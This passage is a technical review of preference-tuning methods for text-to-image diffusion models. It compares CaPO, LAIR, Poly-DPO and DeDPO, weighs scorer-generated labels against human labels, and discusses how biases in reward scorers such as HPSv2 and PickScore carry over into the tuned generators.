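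CaPO's lead over DPO may not come entirely from the finite target, because CaPO also multiplies the error at each noise level by σ(b − ℓ), where ℓ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. At b = 1.5, this factor is close to 1 for very noisy images, 0.82 where signal and noise are equal, and only 0.08 at ℓ = 4, where little noise remains. With the three scorers together, CaPO's win rates were 61.2%, 54.6% and 79.2% with the factor and 56.5%, 51.8% and 70.8% with constant weighting. DPO's win rates on the same frontier-selected pairs were 58.1%, 52.9% and 78.6%, all higher than CaPO's with constant weighting. The finite target therefore explains CaPO's lead only if the DPO runs also had the noise-level factor; otherwise, the factor may explain most of it.

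*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler way to stop, a loss that no longer widens the margin once it reaches a threshold. The method contrasts a set of admired images with images that the generator makes during training. Despite the title, it doesn't train on ranked lists.

Score gaps can also be used to select which pairs to train on, as *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) does. *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) estimates gaps without scoring individual images. It treats each comparison between images as a contest between the generators that made them, estimates each generator's ability, and uses the estimated quality gap in the loss. This takes little computation, but the gap may reflect the difference between the generators better than the difference between the two images.

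### Giving every image its own target

CaPO keeps the score gap but still trains on two images at a time. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, use every score in the list. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, first turns the scores r for N images into shares that add up to 1, then subtracts the average share:

p_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

w_i = p_i − 1/N

Images that score well for their group get a positive weight w and the others get a negative one. The temperature τ controls how strongly the best image dominates. The loss is

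L = −Σ w_i · h(x_i) + (λ/N) · Σ h(x_i)²

The first part rewards the model for raising h on images with positive weights and lowering it on the rest. The second part penalises any large change. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of h for each image:

h(x_i) = N · w_i / (2λ)

These targets are finite and add up to zero within each list. Doubling λ halves them. Unlike CaPO, LAIR gives every image a separate target, so a model can't minimize the loss by getting worse on every image.

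The next table compares the methods on two good images, with invented scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and two bad ones, with invented scores of 0.0 and −0.1. It shows how hard each method pushes each image at the start of training, scaled so that the push on the best image is 1. LAIR's temperature is set to 1.

| Score | Best against worst, DPO or CaPO | All six pairs, equal weights | RankDPO | LAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
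| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.88 |
| −0.1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.65 | −0.91 |

Only LAIR treats the image scored 1.9 as nearly as good as the one scored 2.0. RankDPO ranks it second and pushes it neither up nor down. Whether LAIR's treatment is better depends on the scorer, because LAIR uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

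Wang and colleagues built their training data by grouping the images in Pick-a-Pic into lists by prompt and rescoring them all with PickScore. Training SDXL took about 140 GPU-hours. The table gives GenEval scores and average ImageReward scores on Parti prompts.

| Generator and measure | Untuned | Diffusion-DPO | LAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, GenEval | 42.42 | 43.28 | 51.44 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReward | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
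| SDXL, GenEval | 55.05 | 57.23 | 59.16 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.10 |

The improvement over Diffusion-DPO is large for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and modest for SDXL. SDXL's score on the object-counting part of GenEval fell from 42.81 to 39.69. The comparison uses the publicly released Diffusion-DPO models, which learned from the human choices in Pick-a-Pic, so both the labels and the loss differ.

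A second experiment better isolates the effect of the loss. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the score information and retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 each time. They also wrote their own version of RankDPO because no official code was available.

| Method | What the loss used | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| RankDPO | Order of the list | 21.64 | 0.40 |
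| LAIR, ranks only | Order of the list | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| LAIR, winner only | Which image came first | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| LAIR, full scores (τ = 0.05) | Scores | 21.99 | 0.81 |

Labels that identified only the winner were enough to achieve 95% of the gain in ImageReward, a scorer not used for labelling. Using full scores increased the gain slightly.

Oddly, training on the complete order did worse than training on the winner alone. The order also identifies the winner, so missing information can't be the reason. More likely, evenly spaced ranks split the credit among the better images, while the winner-only version gives it all to one. How concentrated the credit is also depends on the temperature, so a different setting might have helped the version that used ranks.

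This agrees with the Syn-Pic experiment, in which DPO without list weights produced most of the gain. In both cases, picking a good winner mattered far more than ordering the images below it.

### Noisy labels and Poly-DPO

A loss can also take into account how far to trust the labels, which matters because ordinary DPO can give a mislabelled pair a large weight. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, add one term to change this. Let p = σ(β[h(x_w) − h(x_l)]), the model's current probability that the labelled winner is better. Their Poly-DPO loss is

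L = −log p + α(1 − p)

Differentiating with respect to the β-scaled gap gives a push of (1 − p)(1 + αp), which reduces to the ordinary DPO push, 1 − p, when α = 0.

| Model's probability for the labelled winner | Push at α = 0 | At α = 8 | At α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

Under ordinary DPO, a pair at 0.1 counts almost twice as much as an undecided pair at 0.5. At α = 8, it counts about two thirds as much. The lower weight limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also slows learning where the label is right and the model is wrong. A negative α instead reduces the weight of pairs that are already easy for the model.

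Li and colleagues first trained on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic. Five scorers all agreed on only 20.79% of the pairs, which the team takes as a sign of conflicting preferences. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, α = 8 worked best of the ten values tried, and Poly-DPO scored 49.87 on GenEval, compared with 43.00 for Diffusion-DPO. For SDXL, Poly-DPO scored 60.34 and Diffusion-DPO 58.02.

They then built ViPO, a dataset of one million image pairs in five categories of 200,000. Models supplied the labels, but mostly not scorers of the PickScore kind:

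- For prompt match, one generator drew the winner from the original caption and the loser from an altered caption. No judge compared the images.
- For rendered text, character-recognition software picked the image with the correct words. If both images passed or both failed, a vision-language model chose.
- For pictures of people, one vision-language model chose the more accurate image.
- For composition and for aesthetics, three vision-language models voted.

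Eighteen people checked a sample, which also included pairs from a companion video dataset. The automatic labels matched the human majority 81.2% of the time. Li and colleagues say this beats the average annotator, at 74.7%, but elsewhere they report that annotators agreed with the majority 87.2% of the time on average. The labels are decent, but it isn't clear that they are better than a person's.

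On ViPO, Poly-DPO gave similar results for values of α from −1 to 1, so Li and colleagues set α to 0 for all their main experiments on that dataset. This setting reduces Poly-DPO to ordinary Diffusion-DPO, so the ViPO results they list under Poly-DPO are from Diffusion-DPO after an initial round of fine-tuning on winners.

| Generator | GenEval, untuned | After fine-tuning on winners | After DPO as well |
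|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| SDXL | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| SD3.5-Medium | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning on the winning images accounts for most of SD3.5-Medium's gain but very little of SDXL's. It also lowered FLUX.1-dev's accuracy at rendering words from 0.49 to 0.21, and DPO then raised it to 0.69. The model evidently learned something from the rejected images that it did not learn from the winning images alone.

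Li and colleagues suggest that the best α can be used to test data quality, with a large value indicating noisy labels and a value near 0 indicating clean ones. A third dataset, in which they made the pairs too easy by shuffling the losers between prompts, fits the pattern, because a negative α worked best. But the models trained on ViPO had already been fine-tuned on winners, while the Pick-a-Pic models had not, and this may also have changed the best α. For now, a builder with noisy scorer labels has good reason to try a positive α, but less reason to judge the data's quality by which α works best.

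### What released models use

Some recent image models use offline preference training, though people often help with the labelling. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a case close to scorer-ranked pairs. Its developers used vision-language models to produce candidate pairs for objective qualities such as correctly spelled text, had people verify and clean them, and trained with DPO. They say that good pairs for subjective qualities, such as style, are hard to collect at scale.

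According to *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), LongCat-Image's developers used human ratings to build the preference pairs for DPO. They generated six images per prompt and had annotators rate each from 1 to 5. They discarded the 3s and paired images rated 4 or 5 with images rated 1 or 2. They then used learned scorers for online reinforcement learning with GRPO, with separate networks for distortion, artificial appearance, human preference and legible text. The DPO stage ran for 4,000 steps, and the GRPO stage ran for 300 with smaller batches.

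GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, compares each new image's score with the average score of a group of images made for the same prompt. This resembles LAIR's use of a list, except that GRPO's images come from the current generator.

Several models from 2026 learn from scorers mainly through online training. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by a form of GRPO. For text-to-image generation, it uses separate scorers for aesthetics, prompt match and portraits, all trained on human preference data. The developers adjust the scorers' weights during training so that none dominates. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) reports Flow-GRPO with an aesthetic scorer and a prompt-match scorer. *Lens* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with explicit written criteria, although it describes DPO-style methods as relatively simple and stable. *Post-Training Frontier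 Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to two strong models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4.

A fixed dataset can only contain images that some generator has already made, which is one reason to prefer online training. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares one image from a generator tuned with reinforcement learning against the best of several from the untuned generator. When prompts specified where objects should go, people found a correct image among eight from the untuned generator for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the tuned generator was correct for 92%. The tuned generator also solved 20 prompts that the untuned one missed in 128 attempts. A set of 16 candidates for a prompt like that probably contains no correct image for a scorer to rank first. Images from a stronger generator would help, as would generating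 and ranking a new batch after each round of training.

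## Scorer labels compared with human labels

When Wallace and colleagues developed Diffusion-DPO in 2023, they also used scorers to relabel Pick-a-Pic's images. According to *DeDPO*, they proposed taking labels from networks trained on human preferences, such as PickScore and HPSv2, and from networks trained without preference pairs, such as CLIP and LAION Aesthetic.

Relabelling with PickScore can clean the data. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic's clicks, so its labels match most of them, but they differ on some clicks that don't fit the general pattern. Some of those clicks are mistakes or near-random choices between equally good images, and replacing them helps training. Others reflect what users meant by their own prompts. PickScore can't distinguish the two kinds, so relabelling also removes some real preferences.

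### Changing the labels but not the images

If researchers relabel the same images and keep the training method the same, any systematic difference between the tuned generators comes from the labels.

The majority-vote method of Tamboli and colleagues comes close to a direct comparison of scorer and human labels, since it relabels Pick-a-Pic pairs. Diffusion-DPO trained on the human choices had win rates against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 of roughly 71% on HPS, 58% on CLIPScore and 53% on LAION Aesthetic. The majority-vote method's win rates were higher by 14.5, 20.2 and 16.6 percentage points, respectively.

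But without the method's updates to the reference model, the vote's win rates were 63.0%, 60.9% and 53.9%. On the same images, the vote did clearly worse than the human choices on HPS and slightly better on the other two measures, even though all three scorers had helped choose the labels. Most of the method's lead seems to come from updating the reference model.

### Syn-Pic's labelling experiment

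Karthik and colleagues compared several sources of labels by tuning SDXL with ordinary Diffusion-DPO each time.

| Images | Labels | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned SDXL) | – | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| Syn-Pic | Random | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Human | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| Syn-Pic | HPSv2.1 | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| Syn-Pic | Five scorers | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |

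The random labels serve as a control. The best image in a group is rejected as often as it is preferred, so the labels carry no information about which images are good. Any improvement they produce must come from something else, such as exposure to the new images or chance variation between training runs. Random labels raised DSG by 1.01 points, about a quarter of the 4.19-point gain from the five scorers, so the other three quarters depended on the scorers' labels. Random labels barely raised VQAScore.

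The random-label control doesn't measure the full benefit of better images, because a good image helps most when its label trains the generator to imitate it, and half of the random labels were wrong. Some of the 3.18-point gap between random labels and the five scorers therefore reflects the quality of the images the scorers picked, as well as how well they picked them.

HPSv2.1 alone produced most of the improvement. Adding the other four scorers raised DSG by 0.80 and VQAScore by 0.05, while Q-Align fell from 0.83 to 0.81. HPSv2's annotators were told to put beauty before prompt match, so it makes sense that its labels alone would favour visual quality. These differences are small enough that a second training run might change them.

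### Why the human labels had worse images

Training on the five scorers' labels gave a DSG score 2.10 points higher than training on human labels, but the two runs also used different images. Some images in Pick-a-Pic, the human-labeled set, come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which scores 68.09 on DSG, well below untuned SDXL. The scorer-labeled set, Syn-Pic, uses images from four generators, including SD3-Medium, which scores 85.54.

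A user may accurately label the better of two Stable Diffusion 2.1 images, but that image could still be worse than what SDXL would have generated without any tuning. Karthik and colleagues attribute the result to the importance of image quality.

Having people label Syn-Pic's images and the five scorers label Pick-a-Pic's would separate the effect of the labels from that of the images. Without these experiments, the table compares an old dataset with a new one more than it compares people with scorers. One result in the table does favour human labels, which on the old images beat random labels on the new ones by 1.08 on DSG and 1.25 on VQAScore.

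The run on SDXL's own images gives a somewhat fairer comparison because it excludes images from stronger generators. Its Q-Align score was 0.74, the same as with human labels, so the visual-quality advantage disappeared. Prompt match was still higher, but this run used RankDPO instead of ordinary DPO. Subtracting RankDPO's gain over DPO on the four-generator images leaves prompt-match scores of about 78.0 on DSG and 85.5 on VQAScore, compared with 76.7 and 85.7 for human labels. By this rough estimate, scorer labels on SDXL's own images were a little better than human labels on DSG and about level on VQAScore.

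The choice of loss can matter as much as the labels. MaPO, a preference loss that uses no reference model, reached a Q-Align score of 0.80. Diffusion-DPO, trained on Pick-a-Pic with about as many images, reached 0.74. MaPO's DSG score was 74.53, slightly below that of untuned SDXL.

### PickScore's labels against the clicks it learned from

Lee and colleagues used SDXL to generate 16 images for each of the 58,000 prompts in Pick-a-Pic, and PickScore to choose the best and worst of each set. They then trained SDXL on these pairs with ordinary DPO and with their own method, CaPO. This allows a closer comparison, because PickScore was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic, so its labels and the human labels reflect much the same human judgement.

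The table gives average scores on Parti prompts. The figures for untuned SDXL come from the same team's main experiments, which also used Parti.

| Training | PickScore | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SDXL | – | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| Human labels, Diffusion-DPO | 22.71 | 11.59 | 0.834 | 6.049 |
| PickScore labels, DPO | 22.74 | 11.59 | 0.825 | 6.074 |
| PickScore labels, CaPO | 22.83 | 11.71 | 0.838 | 6.141 |

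With ordinary DPO, human labels and PickScore labels gave about the same results on overall preference and beauty. Human labels improved prompt match, raising VQAScore from 0.826 to 0.834, but PickScore labels did not (0.825).

This result is disappointing for scorer labels, which should have benefited from being applied to SDXL's own images. Those images match SDXL's usual resolution, while many of Pick-a-Pic's come from weaker generators. A likely cause is that PickScore is known to score the more attractive image higher than the one that follows the prompt. Picking the best and worst of 16 images amplifies this tendency much more than choosing between two.

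CaPO used the same scorer labels and beat the generator trained on human labels on all four measures, so a better loss can make up for some of the scorer labels' weakness. But CaPO needs scores as well as a winner for each pair, and the test didn't include a generator trained on human labels with an equally improved loss.

Karthik and colleagues' results look more favorable to scorer labels partly because their five scorers included VQAScore, which directly measures how well an image matches its prompt. PickScore labels alone are a reasonable substitute for Pick-a-Pic's human labels when the aim is general appeal, but a poor choice for training a generator to follow prompts.

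### Benchmarks and the user study

RankDPO's largest gains came on T2I-CompBench. The table shows scores before and after Karthik and colleagues tuned SDXL and SD3-Medium on Syn-Pic.

| What the prompts test | SDXL before | SDXL after | SD3-Medium before | SD3-Medium after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 58.79 | 72.33 | 81.31 | 83.26 |
| Shape | 46.87 | 56.93 | 59.06 | 63.45 |
| Texture | 52.99 | 69.67 | 75.91 | 78.72 |
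| Spatial relations | 21.31 | 24.53 | 34.30 | 36.49 |
| Other relations | 31.19 | 31.33 | 31.13 | 31.25 |
| Complex prompts | 32.37 | 45.47 | 47.93 | 48.65 |

SDXL again improved much more than SD3-Medium, which started out stronger. The accuracy of objects' colours and textures improved far more than the accuracy of their placement.

A low starting point may inflate some of SDXL's gains. Lee and colleagues ran the same benchmark and measured untuned SDXL at 60.8 for texture and 46.5 for complex prompts. The complex-prompt score is higher than the one Karthik and colleagues report after tuning, so the two teams must have run the test differently. Their starting scores for colour nearly agree, at 59.2 and 58.8, so the colour gains are safer to compare. RankDPO gained 13.5 points on colour and CaPO gained 5.4.

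On GenEval, SDXL's counting score rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and its score for giving each object its own colour rose from 0.23 to 0.29. SD3-Medium's counting score rose from 0.63 to 0.72.

Similar gains are possible without preference tuning. ELLA replaces SDXL's text encoder with a language model and scores 80.23 on DSG, slightly above RankDPO's 79.26. But it needed 34 million captioned images and about 18 times as much training time as RankDPO, and it makes the generator slower to run.

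Karthik and colleagues asked people to compare images generated from 450 DPG-Bench prompts, judging prompt match and visual quality together. SDXL tuned with RankDPO won 59.9% of comparisons with untuned SDXL and 56.0% of comparisons with SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO on human labels.

If each prompt received one independent vote, the 56.0% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, giving a 95% range of roughly 51% to 61%. So people probably prefer the generator trained on scorer labels, though not by much. This is the best evidence that the whole Syn-Pic recipe can beat training on Pick-a-Pic, but the images and the loss changed too, so we can't tell whether the labels were responsible. DPG-Bench's prompts average 67 words, far more than most people type, which favours a generator tuned to include every detail.

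### Graders that also chose the labels

VQAScore helped to rank Syn-Pic's images and to evaluate the generator trained on them. This makes the evaluation circular, so the generator can score higher by learning VQAScore's mistakes.

The labelling experiment partly tests how much this circularity mattered. When HPSv2.1 alone chose the labels, VQAScore was an independent measure, and it still rose by 1.89 points. Adding VQAScore and three other scorers to the vote raised it by only another 0.05. Circularity therefore explains little of the gain from ordinary DPO. It could explain more of RankDPO's score of 87.52, because RankDPO also uses the size of each image's winning margin in the vote.

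Most of the other measures had no vote in Syn-Pic, but some resemble the scorers that did.

| Measure | How it works | Connection with Syn-Pic's scorers |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | A vision-language model judges whether the image fits the prompt | One of the five |
| DSG | A different model, mPLUG, answers questions about the image | Similar method to VQAScore |
| Q-Align | A vision-language model rates visual quality | No vote |
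| GenEval, objects and counting | An object detector | No vote, and a different kind of network |
| GenEval, colours | CLIP identifies the colour | Three of the five are built on CLIP |
| T2I-CompBench, colour, shape and texture | A BLIP model answers questions | ImageReward is built on BLIP |
| T2I-CompBench, spatial relations | An object detector | No vote, and a different kind of network |
| T2I-CompBench, other relations | CLIPScore | Three of the five are built on CLIP |
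| User study | People choose | None |

A shared backbone is a milder problem than using the same scorer for both training and evaluation. The object detectors and the user study provide the cleanest evidence. They support a real improvement in including the right objects in the right numbers, and a small improvement in overall appeal. The results for position are mixed, since T2I-CompBench's spatial score rose by about 3 points but GenEval's position score fell slightly.

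In their test with Pick-a-Pic prompts, Lee and colleagues used PickScore both to label the data and to grade the results. MPS, VQAScore and VILA were held out in that test, although the team used VQAScore and VILA to label data in other experiments. A scorer is held out only in relation to a particular training set, so it can be a good measure of one generator but a compromised measure of another that was trained on its labels.

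### Correcting many synthetic labels with a few human ones

Developers who have some human labels can combine them with synthetic ones. DeDPO, a debiased version of DPO, trains a model on a small set of human labels and a larger set of synthetic ones, and uses the human labels to estimate the bias in the synthetic ones.

Let ℓ(y) be the DPO loss on a pair with its human label and ℓ(ŷ) the loss with its synthetic label. A model labels every pair, and people label a random sample of them. The DeDPO loss is

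L = average of ℓ(ŷ) over all pairs + average of [ℓ(y) − ℓ(ŷ)] over the human-labelled pairs

Suppose the average loss with synthetic labels is 0.50 over the whole dataset. On the human-labelled sample, it is 0.52 with synthetic labels and 0.60 with human labels. The synthetic labels understate the loss by 0.08, so the corrected estimate for the whole dataset is 0.58.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the synthetic labels are. Since the sample is random, the average of ℓ(ŷ) over it equals the average over the whole dataset in expectation. These averages cancel, leaving the average loss under human labels. Good synthetic labels still help, because they make the correction small and let the estimate use far more pairs.

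The correction gives great weight to pairs whose two labels conflict. If people label a quarter of the data, each conflicting pair contributes four times its human loss minus three times its synthetic loss. Let p be the model's probability for the image the person chose. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards that image with strength 1 − p, which shrinks as the model learns. On a conflicting pair, DeDPO's push is 4 − p, which never falls below 3. The loss on such a pair has no lower limit, so very long training could drive the loss to extreme values. The experiments used short runs of 1,000 steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100 for SDXL.

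*DeDPO* also gives a bound on the tuned model's error. One term is inversely proportional to the total number of pairs. The other grows with the fourth power of the synthetic labeller's error, so halving that error makes the term 16 times smaller. The bound assumes that the labeller and the generator are trained on different data.

The main experiment used 5,000 human-labelled pairs from FiFA, a filtered subset of existing preference data. The team kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and replaced the rest with labels from Qwen2.5-VL-7B or CLIP. On a held-out sample, Qwen's labels matched the human labels on about 80% of pairs and CLIP's on about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The table shows average PickScores on Parti prompts.

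| Labels | Loss | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human | DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen | DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen | DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 CLIP | DPO | 21.46 | 22.50 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 CLIP | DeDPO | 21.90 | 22.57 |

With Qwen's labels, DeDPO performed as well as training on four times as many human labels. Ordinary DPO gained almost nothing from the same synthetic labels, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it did slightly worse with them than without them. The differences are modest in absolute terms. If these numbers are on PickScore's training scale, a gap of 0.20 corresponds to about a 55% predicted chance that the higher-scoring image is preferred.

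If the explanation is right, CLIP's labels should add nothing, because they are no better than chance, and DeDPO should score about the same with them as with the 1,250 human labels alone. For SDXL, it scored 22.57 in both cases. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, nearly the same as with Qwen's and well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. Something other than the information in the synthetic labels must have helped there, perhaps the extra images or the larger pushes.

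On a second dataset, HPDv2, no method had much room to improve. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.61 whether it was trained on 1,250 or 5,000 human labels. Ordinary DPO with Qwen's labels scored 21.69, slightly higher than DeDPO's 21.66.

No people judged the results. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare images for 200 prompts, and on general preference and visual appeal it chose DeDPO's version of SDXL about 57% of the time and the version trained entirely on human labels 27% to 31% of the time. PickScore had given the two generators almost identical scores, so at least one of these automatic judges is a poor guide to human preferences.

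*DeDPO* excludes PickScore, HPSv2 and other scorers trained on large sets of human preferences because it addresses a setting where human labels are scarce. So the experiment doesn't test whether the correction improves labels like Syn-Pic's.

The proof of unbiasedness holds for any source of synthetic labels, including a learned scorer, but the error bound is less certain to apply. If PickScore relabelled the Pick-a-Pic pairs it had trained on, it would agree with the human labels more often on those pairs than on new ones. The correction would then be too small for any new pairs in the dataset.

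### A human spot check

Published agreement rates were measured on other images, so a builder should measure agreement on their own training pairs before relying on scorer labels. A few people who can't see the scorer's choices should label a random sample of the pairs. Each pair should be shown in random left-to-right order, in case people favour one side.

If the scorer agrees with people on a share p of n pairs, the standard error of that share is

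√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70% agreement, 400 pairs give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 65.5% and 74.5%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many pairs.

| Pairs checked | Standard error at 70% agreement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 65.5% to 74.5% |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | 68% to 72% |

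A sample of 400 pairs costs $20 at $0.05 a judgement, and it is enough to tell a useful scorer from a coin flip but not to find problems in a small part of the data. If only 40 of the 400 pairs show people's faces, the standard error for those 40 is 7.2 points. A builder who is worried about faces should separately sample more pairs with faces.

Having a second person label the same pairs shows how often people agree with each other. If two people agree on only 72% of them, a scorer that matches the human labels on 70% is doing nearly as well as a person could, and better labels would have to come from clearer instructions or several votes per pair.

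The same sample can help choose between two scorers. Only the pairs they disagree on matter, since the others count equally for both. Suppose they disagree on 80 of the 400 pairs, and people side with the first scorer on 50 of those and with the second on 30. The first scorer's agreement rate is 5 points higher, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Testing each scorer on a separate set of 400 pairs would raise that error to about 3.2 points, which is too large for us to be confident that the first scorer is better.

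## How a scorer's visual taste reaches the generator

Even if a scorer's labels match people's choices fairly often, training on them can give a generator a tendency nobody wanted when the scorer's mistakes have something in common.

If a score is the sum of an image's true quality and an independent error, each with a variance of 1, the top-scoring image of 16 candidates will score about 2.5 above the group's mean on average, with quality and error each contributing half of that lead.

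Most of a scorer's errors differ from one prompt to the next. It might overrate a blurred hand in one group of candidates and a cluttered background in another. Over thousands of pairs, such errors largely cancel because they don't push the generator in any one direction. But a bias towards bright images helps the brighter candidate on every prompt, so the generator learns brightness along with quality.

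A scorer's bias can affect the generator without being large. Suppose brightness is unrelated to true quality and accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the scorer's error. The table shows what happens when a builder pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one.

| Candidates per prompt | Pairs in which the preferred image is brighter | Average brightness gap, in standard deviations |
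|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 79% | 1.12 |
| 32 | 83% | 1.31 |

The scorer is equally biased in every row, but pairing the highest- and lowest-scored images from a larger group makes the bias stronger in the pairs. With 16 candidates, the generator can easily lower its loss on most pairs by brightening every picture, whatever the prompt.

### Nine scorers on the same task

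Shen and colleagues compared scorers by changing only which one chose the training pairs. They tuned two inpainting generators, BrushNet (diffusion) and FLUX.1 Fill (flow matching). For each prompt and masked image, they generated 16 candidates from different random seeds and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Every run used DPO with a β of 2,000, a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and 2,000 training steps.

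The nine scorers were CLIPScore, LAION Aesthetic, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, VQAScore, UnifiedReward and Perception Encoder, which was trained to match images with text. An ensemble ranked candidates by their average rank across all nine, and a control run used randomly chosen pairs.

GPT-4 served as an outside judge and graded each result out of 100, with 40 points for aesthetics, 30 for how well the filled area fits its surroundings, and 30 for prompt match. The table gives its average grades on two benchmarks.

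| Who chose the pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untuned) | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| CLIPScore | 79.7 | 57.5 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| LAION Aesthetic | 81.6 | 58.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| ImageReward | 80.3 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
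| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.3 | 57.2 | 84.0 | 67.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 80.3 | 57.3 | 84.0 | 68.0 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

Training on random pairs changed almost nothing, so the gains in the other rows come from the scorers' rankings. Training SDXL on Syn-Pic with random labels had helped slightly, but Syn-Pic includes images from stronger generators. Here, the generator being tuned produced all the candidates.

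PickScore's 3.3-point gain for BrushNet on BrushBench is much firmer evidence than HPSv2's narrow lead on FLUX.1 Fill. In a 2026 follow-up, Shen and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for each untuned generator's BrushBench grade, and PickScore's gain on BrushNet is about nine times that. On FLUX.1 Fill, the best and worst of the nine scorers are only 0.8 points apart, so their order could easily change in a repeat.

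Training on PickScore's pairs produced the version of BrushNet that GPT-4 rated highest, but it lowered the model's average HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32. A builder who relied on HPSv2 would therefore have rejected that version. Training on HPSv2's own pairs raised BrushNet's scores on HPSv2, HPSv3 and LAION Aesthetic, but its GPT-4 ratings improved little. Shen and colleagues suspect that many scorers share HPSv2's biases. HPSv3 probably does, since its training data includes pairs from HPSv2's dataset.

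### Bright pictures from HPSv2, muted ones from PickScore

Shen and colleagues looked at the tuned generators' pictures and found that HPSv2's pairs had led to bright light, vivid colours and crowded, detailed compositions, while PickScore's pairs had led to dimmer light, muted colours and simpler compositions. They followed up by having GPT-4 rate these qualities on BrushBench.

| Generator | Who chose the pairs | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
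|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

When trained on the two scorers' pairs, the BrushNet generators differed by 10.6 points in colour and the FLUX.1 Fill generators by 1.2. Another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, ranked the generators in the same order on all three qualities, but its colour scores for the BrushNet generators differed by only 3.0 points.

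HPSv2's bias probably comes from its training data, HPDv2. Shen and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from HPDv2 and 1,000 from Pick-a-Pic, and had GPT-4 rate the winners and losers.

| Dataset | Winners' lead in brightness | In composition | In colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

HPDv2's annotators were told to put beauty first, and many of its pairs compare an image from a crude early generator with one from a better generator. If the better generator's images were also more colourful and detailed, a scorer trained on these pairs could learn to treat colour and detail as signs of quality.

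PickScore's apparent preference for dim, muted pictures is harder to explain from its training data. Pick-a-Pic's winners and losers look alike on all three qualities, so a scorer trained on them should be neutral. PickScore may seem to prefer muted pictures only in comparison with HPSv2. We can't tell from the ratings, because they don't include the untuned generators. However, BrushNet's HPSv2 score fell after training on PickScore's pairs, which suggests that its pictures did move away from what HPSv2 rewards.

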